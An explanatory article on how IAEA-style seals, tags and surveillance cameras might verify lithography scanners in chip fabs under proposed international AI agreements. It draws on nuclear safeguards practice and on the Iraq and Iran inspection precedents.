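# Tamper-evident seals and surveillance cameras on chipmaking equipment

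## What would seals and cameras in a chip fab be asked to show?

Tamper-evident seals and surveillance cameras help inspectors find out whether anyone moved, opened or used equipment while they were away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has installed thousands of these devices at nuclear facilities. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrain the most powerful AI systems by controlling the specialised chips needed to train them. Parties to such an agreement would want proof that nobody was secretly making chips, and some of that proof might have to come from the machines inside chip factories.

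### Fabs and scanners

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines then etch the surface or add material to it. Modern lithography machines are called scanners because they sweep the light across the wafer. The patterns are smaller than a virus, according to freeCodeCamp's *The Lithography Handbook*, and a scanner has to place billions of them almost perfectly.

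The two main classes of scanner are named after the light they use. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and can print finer features. IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* explains that the Dutch company ASML makes every EUV scanner in the world, and that no other kind of tool can print the smallest patterns. Chip production, the next step in the supply chain, is also concentrated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. Probably only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips.

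An agreement that covered only EUV scanners would therefore give inspectors few buildings to visit, but it would miss any AI chips made with DUV scanners. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) projects that China's several hundred DUV machines will be able to print millions of high-end logic dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) in 2026, and that Huawei would then package these dies into AI processors. An agreement that included DUV would have to cover several hundred machines in China alone, many of them presumably in fabs that also make ordinary chips.

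### Seals, tags, cameras and continuity of knowledge

A seal shows afterwards if someone got in, but does not keep them out. A tag identifies one object and is hard to copy or move to another. An ordinary serial plate is a weak tag because a competent workshop can copy it. A camera records what happens in front of it between visits.

The IAEA calls the combined use of barriers, seals and cameras "containment and surveillance." *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains the reasoning behind it. Inspectors account for the nuclear material once, and if the containers and cameras then show no sign of access, that accounting still holds and they don't need to repeat it. Specialists call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge," and it can be no more reliable than the first accounting.

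For a scanner, that first check would involve more than a count, because the inspectorate (the body that checks compliance) would have to establish which machine it was looking at, what the machine could do and which parts it contained. The check would take place in a building run by the host, meaning the inspected state and the company that owns the fab. Any break in the record, even an innocent one, would force the inspectorate to repeat the check. Engineers have to open a working scanner for maintenance, whereas stored nuclear material can sit untouched for long periods.

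### Four claims about a machine

The published proposals do not spell out which statements about a chipmaking machine the devices would support. Four candidates follow from what the proposals are trying to achieve:

1. A declared machine is still where the host said it was.
2. A machine that the host declared idle has not run.
3. Nobody has modified the machine.
4. Nobody has diverted the machine's modules to an undeclared machine.

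Presence is probably the easiest of these to support. The violation would be moving a scanner to a secret fab, perhaps leaving an older model or an empty housing in its place. A tag is the most direct safeguard because inspectors can use it to tell the declared machine from a substitute. Baker gives the same reason for using unique identifiers in nuclear arms control. A seal across the fastenings between machine and floor would show if someone had undone them. A camera on the bay or the loading dock would have a good chance of recording the removal, since moving a scanner takes time and equipment.

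A dispute in June 2026 suggests why it matters to confirm where a machine is. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington feared one of its EUV scanners had reached China in breach of export restrictions. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine, or any component or module specially designed for one, according to *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, Reuters). *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reported that no evidence for the suspicion had become public by late July. A statement about what ASML shipped does not by itself establish where every machine is now, because a customer could move or resell one. Tags and seals examined on site by a third party would leave less room for dispute. Because ASML is the only manufacturer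 of EUV scanners, a complete list of machines to tag is at least conceivable.

A host that had declared a scanner idle could run it between two visits, remove the wafers and switch it off again, which might leave the machine looking exactly as it did before. Evidence of use would therefore have to come from something the scanner needs in order to run. A seal on the power disconnect or the wafer port would show that someone had reopened it, and a camera at the port would record the wafers. A tag would confirm only the machine's identity. If the host has to keep the power on to preserve the equipment, a seal on the disconnect would be no use, and inspectors would have to monitor the wafer port instead.

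The UN Special Commission in Iraq set a precedent for using cameras this way when it placed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to confirm that no prohibited activity took place there (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). But a firing rocket engine is hard to miss, while a scanner looks much the same from the outside whether it is running or idle.

A host could also breach an agreement without moving a scanner from its declared place, by fitting parts or software that raised the machine's output or precision, or by disabling an instrument that counted wafers. Upgrades are a practical concern, and Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to restrict China's ability to upgrade older lithography machines as well as to buy them. Seals on covers and service doors would show that someone had opened the machine but not what they did inside,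 and most entries would be legitimate repairs. Tags on individual parts would expose a swapped part. A camera pointed into the open machine might distinguish a repair from an upgrade, but it could also record trade secrets. None of these devices would detect a software change made without opening a cover.

The last claim concerns modules, the parts that engineers replace as a unit, such as the mirror that collects light in an EUV scanner. The host could report good modules as worn out, or order more spares than it needed, and send the surplus to a scanner that the inspectorate did not know about. The declared machine would still have all its parts, so checking that they were present would not reveal the diversion. The inspectorate would have to rely mainly on tags and a record of each module from delivery to return or destruction, which would mean tracking parts well beyond the machine and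 possibly beyond the fab. A seal over the fastening would show that a module had been removed, and cameras at the exits might record it leaving.

All four claims are about machines the host has declared, and a secret fab would have no seals. To find secret fabs, Baker proposes using satellites and other intelligence tools, the sales records of companies that supply fabs, and on-demand inspections of suspect sites.

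### What researchers have proposed for fabs

Baker comes closest to a scheme for the machines themselves, in an appendix on how states could verify their accounts of AI chips. Baker labels the scheme hypothetical and "not a policy suggestion". States would report their cutting-edge chips to an international organisation, along with the machines that make them. The appendix then works through the ways to cheat:

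- A fab might under-report what its declared machines produce. Instruments on the machines or on their power systems could measure production, and inspectors could look for undeclared purchases of materials.
- A fab might hide extra machines. Inspectors would search for them and compare the building with its declared design to find secret rooms.
- In either case, a permanent monitoring post at the perimeter would look for undeclared chips on their way out. It would also look for undeclared machines and machine components on their way in.
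- A host might claim to have scrapped chips or machines that it had kept. Inspectors would attend the destruction, and unattended surveillance equipment would back them up.

Baker's summary of measures lists neither seals nor cameras for cutting-edge fabs. It lists video cameras for data centres and chip stores, for chips and chipmaking machines in transit, and "perhaps" for a few highly centralised suppliers. Monitoring of the machines in fabs relies on built-in instruments and perimeter monitoring.

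In a footnote, Baker considers whether inspectors could examine chipmaking machines directly to confirm that the machines build the required features into chips from the start. Baker writes that this might be feasible, but that it could be significantly harder and more disruptive than inspecting chips soon after production and could raise stronger concerns about information security. The footnote covers only that purpose, but the same doubts apply to showing that nobody has modified a scanner, because inspectors would have to examine the scanner thoroughly before sealing it. The doubts are much weaker for showing that a scanner is present, which inspectors could confirm without opening it. Baker tentatively judges the whole scheme to be highly reliable, but that judgment concerns accounts of chips and is not an estimate for machines.

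Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest a simpler use for scanners. Inspectors could count the lithography machines in a fab, or measure its floor area, to set an upper bound on the number of chips it can make. They could also examine a sample of partly made chips. A count of machines is valid on the day of the visit, and tags and seals are meant to show whether it still holds at the next one. Wasil and colleagues do not make that connection. They propose that inspectors might stay at the fab continuously, and their precedents for fab inspections are the chemical weapons inspectorate and the organisation preparing to verify the nuclear test ban. They do cite the IAEA's seals as the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspection, but they do so in their section on data centres.

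*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a catalogue of possible measures, has an entry for fabs that combines inspectors, cameras, interviews with employees and inventory audits. These would confirm that a plant puts the agreed features into its chips, has the capacity it claims and does not make or distribute chips without authorisation. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high and the development time as under a year. The entry is a few lines long and does not mention seals or specify where the cameras would go. They describe their ratings as rough, and this one covers the whole set of measures, in which inspectors could do most of the checking, so it is weak evidence that a camera could show that a scanner is idle. A separate entry covers tracking chipmaking inputs, from raw materials to EUV machines, which they rate as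 medium feasibility with one to three years of development.

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues has the most formal wording. Article VI would have a new technical body monitor chip production, but it leaves the methods to an annex that does not yet exist. Seals and cameras would still have a use under three of its provisions. Production would stop at any facility where monitoring was not feasible, so somebody would have to confirm that the machines there stayed idle. The technical body would oversee the decommissioning or conversion of a monitored plant, after which monitoring would end. And no party could transfer equipment for making AI chips without authorisation, which would restrict where the machines could be.

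Article V forbids salvaging components from decommissioned AI chips unless the technical body authorises it. Article VI has no matching rule for decommissioned scanners, although their modules could keep an undeclared machine running. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues also consider a ban on all new AI chips. They accept that even a ban would need some monitoring, to confirm that plants made only other kinds of chip or had shut down.

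### Proposals for data centres

Researchers have been more specific about tamper-evident equipment in data centres, the buildings where AI chips run. Article VII of the same draft lists "tamper-proof cameras" among the ways to verify how chips are used. Where no method gives enough assurance, operators would have to power the chips down, and inspectors or other approved means would continually verify that they stayed off. In the notes to this article, Scher and colleagues quote the IAEA's figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Scher and Thiergart are also more specific about data centres than about fabs. They say cameras should focus on the chips to confirm that nobody removes, adds or modifies them, which are the same presence and modification claims as for scanners.

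The hardware is unfinished even for data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes six largely independent layers of verification, lists tamper-proof enclosures for servers among the things that still have to be designed and manufactured. A finished enclosure might not help much in a fab anyway, because operators can replace a failed server but have to repair a scanner where it stands.

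*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rough measure of the imbalance by comparing eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include tamper-proof cameras at the facilities where chips run, three include inspections of fabs, and two include export controls on fab equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider the imbalance urgent because they think nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today. They add that tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen controls later, as dangerous AI needs fewer chips and smaller fabs begin to matter.

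*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes cooperating with fabrication companies and dismantling finished chips for analysis. These measures would monitor what a fab makes, not the state of its machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of fabs as deployable now, but inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. At nuclear sites, seals and cameras cover the time between inspections. None of these proposals specifies a seal for a scanner, and as of December 2026 no published trial of seals on chipmaking equipment has come to light.

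## How do the IAEA's seals and cameras work?

The IAEA's seals range from metal ones that cost about a dollar to electronic ones that cost thousands, but inspectors use them all in much the same way. They seal a container, hatch or cabinet, record the seal's identifying features, and come back months or years later to look for changes.

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), inspectors have to examine the container, the wire or other fastening, and the seal when they return. A host could cut a hole in the back of a container without touching the seal, splice the wire, or swap the seal for a copy.

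### The metal cap seal and its replacement

For most of its history, the IAEA has relied on a seal with a copper and brass cap no larger than a coin. Richter (2008), in *Containment and Surveillance*, traces it to a US Internal Revenue Service seal that the IAEA was using by late 1966. The inside of each cap has random scratches and smears of solder, which IAEA staff photograph before the seal leaves headquarters in Vienna. To attach the seal, an inspector loops a multistrand wire around whatever has to stay shut, threads it between the base and the cap, and snaps the two together.

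On a later visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna. Staff there open it and compare the marks with the photograph. If the marks don't match, someone has swapped the seal. Staff also look for signs that someone forced the cap or tampered with the wire. Heidi Smartt, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, told Nuclear Engineering International that examiners feel each seal and study its appearance for anything that worries them, which Smartt called "relatively subjective." A seal contains perhaps a dollar's worth of material but is expensive to check, because the work takes up about two members of staff. The inspectors have also left the site by the time anyone knows the result.

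The IAEA designed the Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS) so that inspectors could check on the spot whether it had been tampered with. It consists of aluminium and polycarbonate parts with unique patterns etched into their surfaces. "Passive" means that it has no battery or electronics. In *Small device, big effect*, Wagman describes how inspectors use it. After fitting the seal without tools, the inspector enters its location in a handheld reader and takes three reference photographs, which go to headquarters. At the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again with the reader and compares the two sets. The reader also logs who attached and checked each seal, where and when, a record that staff used to manage by hand, according to the IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology*.

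Changing the agency's standard seal has taken years. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that the IAEA had to balance cost, security and usability, and that the old seal had become ingrained in the culture of inspection. The agency planned to expand use of the FVPS from 2023. The IAEA's annual report for July 2024 to June 2025, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), still describes the replacement as gradual.

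Both seals show whether someone has broken in, but not when or how often. That is enough for a cask that nobody should open. But an inspector who found a broken seal on a scanner could not tell whether someone had made only a declared repair or had also made an undeclared one afterward.

### Fibre-optic and electronic seals

The COBRA seal uses a bundle of plastic optical fibres in place of the wire. Both ends of the loop go into the body of the seal, and closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random. When an inspector shines a light through the loop, the fibre ends form a pattern nobody could have chosen in advance. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and again at each check. A match shows that the seal is the original and the loop is intact (Fournier, 2016, *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*). Anyone who cut and rejoined the loop would have to reproduce the pattern.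 Reflective particles scattered through the plastic body appear in the same photograph and make the seal harder to copy.

Fournier says the IAEA deploys about 2,000 COBRA seals a year. Inspectors typically fit them alongside metal caps, so a cheat would have to defeat two seals that work differently. A COBRA seal costs about a hundred dollars, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

For spent fuel under water, the IAEA has a bolt-shaped seal that replaces one of the ordinary bolts in a container lid. The seal contains randomly arranged metal discs and a part that breaks when someone removes the bolt. Inspectors read the arrangement of the discs with ultrasound. They can still identify the bolt after it has broken, which helps them work out which container someone opened.

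The electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) monitors a loop of optical fibre by sending a pulse of laser light through it about eight times a second. It records the date, time and duration of any opening of the loop. The fibre is nine thousandths of a millimetre across, and in 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to splice it between two pulses. The loop can be more than a kilometre long. Inspectors can connect up to 32 seals in a chain and read them all through one connection, on site or remotely. The main batteries last two years, and a tamper-indicating housing protects the electronics.

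Fournier notes that national authorities and plant operators may attach or detach electronic seals, and that inspectors then compare the recorded changes with the activities the host declared. Inspectors would have reason for suspicion if an opening was undeclared or lasted much longer than the declared work required. Of the IAEA's seals, this kind probably suits a scanner best, because it would keep recording while engineers opened a cover for a repair. However, electronic seals cost a few thousand dollars each, much more than the others, and a fab with many machines might need hundreds.

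The IAEA has begun to replace the EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS). "Active" means the seal has power and monitors itself, and "asymmetric" presumably refers to its encryption. By mid-2025 the IAEA had deployed the new seal at eight facilities in four states. In 2024 it finalised the design of a wireless version, which would be easier to fit in a crowded building because it needs no data cables, but the host would have to accept radio transmissions there.

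### Surveillance cameras

A seal covers one opening, while a camera can cover a room and show what moved through it. The IAEA installs cameras in storage areas, around the ponds where spent fuel cools, and at points nuclear material could pass through. The camera sits in a tamper-indicating housing and has a long-lasting battery that keeps it running without outside power. A fisheye lens can take in more than 180 degrees, and one camera can record up to four fields of view at once.

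The cameras take still pictures at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more. Fournier reports that stills conserve the battery and are easier to analyse than film. The IAEA sets the interval so that the camera takes at least two pictures of any moving item, because two pictures show which way it was going. For example, if removing a heavy cask took at least twenty minutes, a picture every ten minutes would be enough. If someone could carry a scanner module past the camera in one minute, the interval would have to be thirty seconds or less.

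Shorter intervals produce far more pictures. One of the IAEA's older cameras could store up to 150,000 images on a two-gigabyte card. At one picture every ten minutes, the card would last almost three years. At one every thirty seconds, it would last 52 days, and at one every second, less than two days. Storage has become much cheaper since then, but someone still has to review the pictures.

A camera can also be set to save pictures only when triggered. The trigger can be a change in the scene, which software in the camera detects by comparing successive views, or a signal from another device, such as an electronic seal or a radiation detector. Richter reports that triggering on scene changes can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20 compared with taking them at a fixed interval. The reduction depends on the scene being still most of the time. In a fab, where people and automated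 carriers pass the machines all day, it would be much smaller unless the camera were aimed only at something that rarely moved, such as a service door.

The camera stores its pictures in its own memory and, where the host allows it, also sends encrypted copies to Vienna or a regional office. The IAEA has used remote monitoring routinely since 1997, mainly to save inspectors' time. The equipment also sends a status report every night, which gives technicians early warning when a device is failing. The IAEA says remote data collection and other unattended equipment have played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has limited inspectors' access.

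### Reviewing the pictures

In the 1970s inspectors sometimes had to develop surveillance film in their hotel bathtubs and then look through it on a viewer. Now software first confirms that the pictures are authentic, checks for missing or black frames, and marks those in which something moved. An inspector then examines the marked pictures and decides whether they fit the operations that the host declared. If a cask leaves a pond on a different day from the one declared, that needs an explanation, as does a gap in the record.

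Software that only detects movement will flag a passing cleaner as well as a cask. The IAEA has therefore been developing deep-learning software, which learns from example pictures what to look for. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It reports a "substantial reduction" in the time inspectors spend on review but doesn't say how large the reduction is or how often the software misses something. The European Commission is supporting a tool that will train more models and add a second way of detecting objects.

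These results are encouraging for a fab, where the volume of pictures would be a problem, but software trained to recognise nuclear equipment would need new examples to recognise a collector mirror on a trolley. Someone would have to photograph those examples inside working fabs, and the companies might object.

### Lasers that check containers and guard areas

A seal protects the joint between a container and its lid, but someone might cut through a wall or a weld instead. To detect this, the IAEA uses laser mapping for containment verification. When a container goes into service, a laser scans the weld that closes it and maps the weld's cracks, pits and dents in three dimensions. Inspectors scan the weld again later and compare the maps, because a weld that someone had cut and remade would have a different surface. Inspectors used the system in 2024 to verify casks of spent fuel in Canada,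 and tests continued in Romania.

A related system identifies cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, by tiny irregularities in their surfaces. Inspectors record these "fingerprints" with a portable unit, and a fixed unit identifies the cylinders as they move between process areas. The surface serves as a tag that nobody can remove. A similar method might identify scanner modules if each had an accessible surface that cleaning and repair left unchanged.

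A laser curtain monitors the boundary of a storage area and registers anything that crosses it, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask inside. Richter describes an earlier IAEA project in which a laser scanned a layer just above the water of a storage pool to detect objects being removed. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had laser curtains at five facilities in four states and had completed field tests at a spent-fuel store in Germany. A curtain could show that nobody had approached a lithography scanner that the host had declared idle, but around a working scanner it would register every operator and engineer.

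### How much equipment is there, and how reliable is it?

The latest totals are for 2025, when the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field. They come from a video that the IAEA showed at a symposium in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2022 about 275 of the agency's roughly 870 safeguards staff regularly went into the field as inspectors, and it was responsible for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its verifications in 2023 took 14,302 days in the field, or about four and a half days each. By mid-2025 its register of safeguards equipment, which includes laboratory and computer equipment, listed about 55,600 items that had cost more than €259 million.

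Published counts of seals vary partly because some cover installed seals and others cover seals that inspectors verified during the year. The figure of more than 23,000 that Scher and colleagues quote matches Fournier's count of seals installed at nuclear facilities. The American Nuclear Society gives 24,800 installed seals for a year in which 183 states had safeguards agreements in force. The figure for 2025 is a count of verified seals, as are the IAEA's totals of 27,900 for 2021 and 26,000 for 2023. Such a count leaves out any seal that inspectors didn't check that year, and may include a seal more than once if they checked it at several visits. The fall since 2021 therefore need not mean that fewer seals are in use.

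Some counts also cover only certain types of seal. Wagman's figure of over 17,000 for 2021 is for passive seals, and Fournier's figure of about 16,000 a year is for metal caps. For 2009, the IAEA gave separate counts for seals that inspectors had detached and verified (19,662) and seals that they had verified in place (8,532).

As for reliability, the IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals, radiation-measuring systems and unattended monitors exceeded 99.9 percent availability between July 2024 and June 2025. It defines availability as follows:

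availability = 1 − (system failures ÷ total number of system uses)

That means fewer than one use in a thousand ended in a system failure. The figure is a share of uses, not of time. The IAEA attributes the low rate to preventive maintenance and built-in spare capacity, so individual parts may well fail more often than whole systems do. The figure excludes metal caps and the FVPS, which have no electronics to fail.

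Availability does not measure false alarms or missed tampering. If someone moved a cask behind a pillar while the camera was working normally, that would not count as a failure. Presumably, neither would an electronic seal correctly recording a break in its loop after a technician accidentally snagged the fibre.

No published figure fills this gap. Richter explains that the IAEA used to aim for a numerical probability of detecting diversion, but such a number is possible only where inspectors regularly measure the nuclear material. Seals and cameras can indicate that something irregular happened, and inspectors then have to find out what it was. The 99.9 percent figure is good evidence that such equipment can run unattended for long periods, but not that it would catch a determined cheat at a nuclear site or in a fab.

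### The working conditions these devices assume

Most IAEA seals stay in place for several months or years. The IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* describes the basic task as closing a container, a room or a cask and returning three years later. Richter gives the example of a device that must run without failing during a three-month absence. According to the IAEA, cameras work best in storage areas where few activities could be mistaken for the removal of material. If the lamps go out, a camera may keep running on its battery but produce an inconclusive record, so the IAEA developed a battery-powered backup lamp. Where material is hard to reach and remeasure, inspectors often use two devices that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

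In a table of devices for different kinds of plant, Richter suggests seals and cameras for fuel in storage, but mostly cameras and counters for fuel that operators are handling. Cameras take pictures less often in storage facilities than at enrichment plants. The IAEA has also developed an instrument for these plants that continuously measures the enrichment of the uranium in the pipes. Its parts sit in boxes that are sealed to protect them from tampering.

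In CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, operators replace fuel bundles several times a day while the reactor is running, which is too often to seal and unseal the fuel each time. Radiation detectors instead track the bundles into the core and out to the storage pond. A typical CANDU reactor has around 20 sensors, according to Fournier, and inspectors often look at the pictures and radiation readings together to see what caused a change. In a fab, inspectors would need some other signal to compare with the pictures, such as a scanner's power use or its count of wafers.

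Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel is the closest IAEA case to equipment that is opened and closed often. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application, verification and removal* (2017) expects sealing work there about once a day for several decades. The IAEA lets an operator either apply a seal or remove it, but not both, so inspectors would have to be continuously present at one or more sites. The proposed solution is a seal that operators could apply, verify and remove themselves with the IAEA's approval. A fab whose engineers opened sealed covers that often would need either a seal of this kind or a resident inspector.

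## Have factories and machine tools been monitored this way before?

Inspectors have used tags, seals and cameras on production machinery in at least two countries, Iraq in the 1990s and Iran after 2015. In both countries, the devices gave useful evidence until the government stopped cooperating, and then the inspectors lost track of the machines.

### Iraq's missile and chemical plants

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq could still make shorter-range missiles, pesticides and medicines, often with "dual-use" machines that could also make banned weapons. The UN Special Commission had to check that Iraq used these machines only for permitted work, while the IAEA monitored equipment relevant to nuclear weapons. Iraq refused to accept the monitoring plan until November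 1993, and full monitoring of missile plants began in summer 1994.

By July 1994 the commission had installed 41 cameras at 15 missile-related sites and tagged 182 pieces of equipment, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). It also tagged 240 key pieces of chemical production equipment, such as reaction vessels and distillation columns, and later supervised the destruction of 40 of them. Another 30 cameras covered six chemical sites.

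The commission's own review of January 1999 gives the fullest account of how the system worked. In *Letter dated 27 January 1999*, ambassadors Türk and van Walsum (1999) asked the Security Council to circulate it. By then the commission had 74 cameras at 15 missile facilities and a list of about 80 missile-related sites to inspect. The review reports only 38 tagged pieces of dual-use equipment in the missile area, probably because this category is narrower than the one used in 1994.

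The commission chose about 50 "check points" to monitor rather than every machine. These were stages of production that a critical missile part had to pass through, and the commission kept most of them under continuous camera surveillance. One was the flow-forming machine, which shaped sections of a missile's combustion chamber. Staff used the pictures to estimate how many parts Iraq was making, and therefore how many missiles it could build. Lithography would be a natural check point in a fab because every wafer has to go through a scanner.

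Iraq had to declare all the equipment at its 12 most important missile facilities and notify the commission whenever it moved any. Its twice-yearly missile declarations ran to about 1,000 pages each. Inspectors based in Baghdad made about 350 visits a year to missile sites, mostly without notice, and confirmed that the tagged machines were there. The notification rule would have covered a machine sent away for repair, but presumably not one repaired or modified in place.

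### What the system in Iraq caught and missed

The commission judged that it could reliably monitor declared missile production and the machines it had identified. It had also tagged several thousand missiles belonging to Iraq's armed forces. Like an intact seal, an intact tag indicated that nobody had modified the missile. The commission found no forbidden modifications, but its inspectors checked at most 10 percent of the missiles at a time, and at most three times a year. Finding a few modified missiles could therefore have taken up to three years. An inspectorate that checked only a sample of the seals in a fab would face a similar delay.

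The biggest failures came from what Iraq had left out of its declarations, because tags and cameras could not help with equipment that was missing from the first inventory. In April 1995 the commission reported that Iraq was cooperating fully with the monitoring system. That August a senior Iraqi general, Hussein Kamal, left the country, and the commission then obtained a large cache of documents. They showed that Iraq had seriously misled it for four years and had continued prohibited activities even under monitoring. Iraq had also removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant before inspectors first arrived in 1991, and it moved them around in shipping containers until 1996.

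The system had limits at declared sites too. According to the review that Türk and van Walsum circulated, it could not reliably detect design work or small-scale prototype production, because staff could clear away the evidence before inspectors arrived. In 1996 inspectors discovered an undeclared pilot plant for a missile propellant by inspecting a site that was not on the list, rather than through a camera.

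The commission had more than 200 long-term staff and employed an average of 700 visiting specialists a year. Its budget was about $35 million a year, and governments donated the cameras and tags. Inspectors on the chemical team usually stayed three months and needed about two months to learn the job. Missile experts were hard to recruit because there were few of them and industry paid them well. An inspectorate would probably have the same trouble recruiting lithography engineers.

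### How monitoring in Iraq ended

On 29 October 1997 Iraq took steps to exclude Americans from the inspection teams. About a week later Richard Butler, the head of the UN Special Commission, reported that Iraq had apparently moved "significant pieces of dual-capable equipment" out of the cameras' view (Los Angeles Times, *Official Suspects Iraq of Using Halt in Inspections to Hide Equipment*). Some pictures had gone dark and others showed sandbags. Butler's deputy, Charles Duelfer, told reporters that when the lights came back on, "there was nothing there" (United Nations, *Press Briefing by Special Commission on Iraqi Disarmament*, 1997). Iraq said it had moved the equipment because it feared an American attack.

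The White House (1997) accused Iraq of removing cameras and tampering with other monitoring equipment. At least one camera may have been damaged by accident. Iraq's foreign minister, Al-Sahaf (1997), wrote that an engine had exploded on a test stand and damaged the camera.

By mid-December Iraq said it had put everything back. Inspectors confirmed this at the facilities they had visited so far, and found no evidence of misuse except for one possible case at a chemical plant. The commission still concluded in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997* (1997) that the removals had seriously harmed monitoring. Inspectors could use a tag to confirm that the right machine had come back, but not to find out what Iraq had done with it in the meantime.

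Inspections stopped altogether in December 1998 and did not resume until November 2002. The inspectors then had to repeat the initial survey at every site they had inspected before 1998. They identified what each building was for, checked the tagged equipment again and applied new seals and tags, according to the Acronym Institute.

Inspectors left Iraq again in March 2003, shortly before the US-led invasion. Satellite images later showed that someone had dismantled entire buildings that had held IAEA-sealed milling machines, flow-forming machines and electron-beam welders. The IAEA (2004) told the Security Council that it had traced some industrial items from monitored sites to other countries but had found none of this high-precision equipment. The seals and tags could have identified the machines if anyone had found them, but could not help anyone locate them.

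### Iran's centrifuge workshops

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. In its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran accepted 20 years of containment and surveillance on centrifuge rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin) and bellows (flexible joints in the rotor). Iran would declare its whole stock of these parts, and the IAEA would count and number them, including those already inside centrifuges.

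The deal also covered the equipment for making centrifuge parts. Iran had to declare its flow-forming machines, its filament-winding machines (which wind fibre into tubes) and its mandrels (the forms that shape the tubes). The IAEA could monitor them continuously to confirm that Iran made only the centrifuges the deal allowed. The Iran deal is the closer of the two precedents to what an agreement on chips might require, because it combined an inventory of parts with checks on how the host used particular machines.

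Inspectors found violations while they had access. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, compiled a list of them from an IAEA report (FDD 2019). Iran had used declared machines for work beyond what the deal allowed, and had made rotor tubes from carbon fibre that was not under the required surveillance. By then the United States had left the deal and reimposed sanctions, and Iran was openly reducing its own compliance.

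On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures" in eight days. These included measures for centrifuge component manufacturing, according to an IAEA report circulated by the United Nations (2021). IAEA cameras continued recording at several sites, but Iran kept the footage and said it would hand it over only when the United States lifted its sanctions.

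### The attack on Karaj

One of these sites was a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, where the IAEA had four cameras. An apparent act of sabotage damaged the workshop on 23 June 2021. Iran blamed Israel, and then removed all four cameras. When inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, one had been destroyed, another was badly damaged and two seemed intact, according to Bloomberg (2021).

The destroyed camera's storage unit was missing. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, found the unit's disappearance "very strange", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Iran said the sabotage had destroyed the recordings, but nobody outside Iran could establish whether that was true or someone had taken them.

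On 12 September Iran agreed to let inspectors service their equipment and replace memory cards that were nearly full, but it then excluded the workshop at Karaj. An Iranian envoy wrote on Twitter that security and judicial investigations there were continuing (Euronews, 2021). The IAEA considered the exclusion a breach of the agreement. Iran turned inspectors away from the workshop once in September and twice in October, while press reports suggested that production had resumed (Arms Control Association, *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*).

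Iranian officials also alleged, without giving evidence, that the attackers had used the cameras to plan the sabotage, Gambrell (2021) reported in *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*. Grossi called the idea that someone had hacked the cameras "absurd" because they could not transmit data once installed, according to The Daily Star's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA cameras for nuclear site*.

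Iran and the IAEA reached a compromise on 15 December. Iranian security and judicial officials would analyse a sample camera with inspectors present, and the agency would install replacements by the end of the month (IAEA, 2021). Iran would still keep the footage. The new cameras could not show what had happened in the previous six months, when the workshop had no cameras.

A month later Iran announced that it would make rotor tubes and bellows in Esfahan instead, and told the IAEA to adjust its monitoring, according to a Reuters story carried by Sawt Beirut International. Iran then moved the Karaj machines to Natanz, its main enrichment site. The IAEA reported that the machines were still under its seals there and so were not operating. It could not confirm whether production in Esfahan had begun, because Iran still had the camera recordings (the Crisis Group, an organisation that studies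 conflicts).

### Iran since the attacks of 2025

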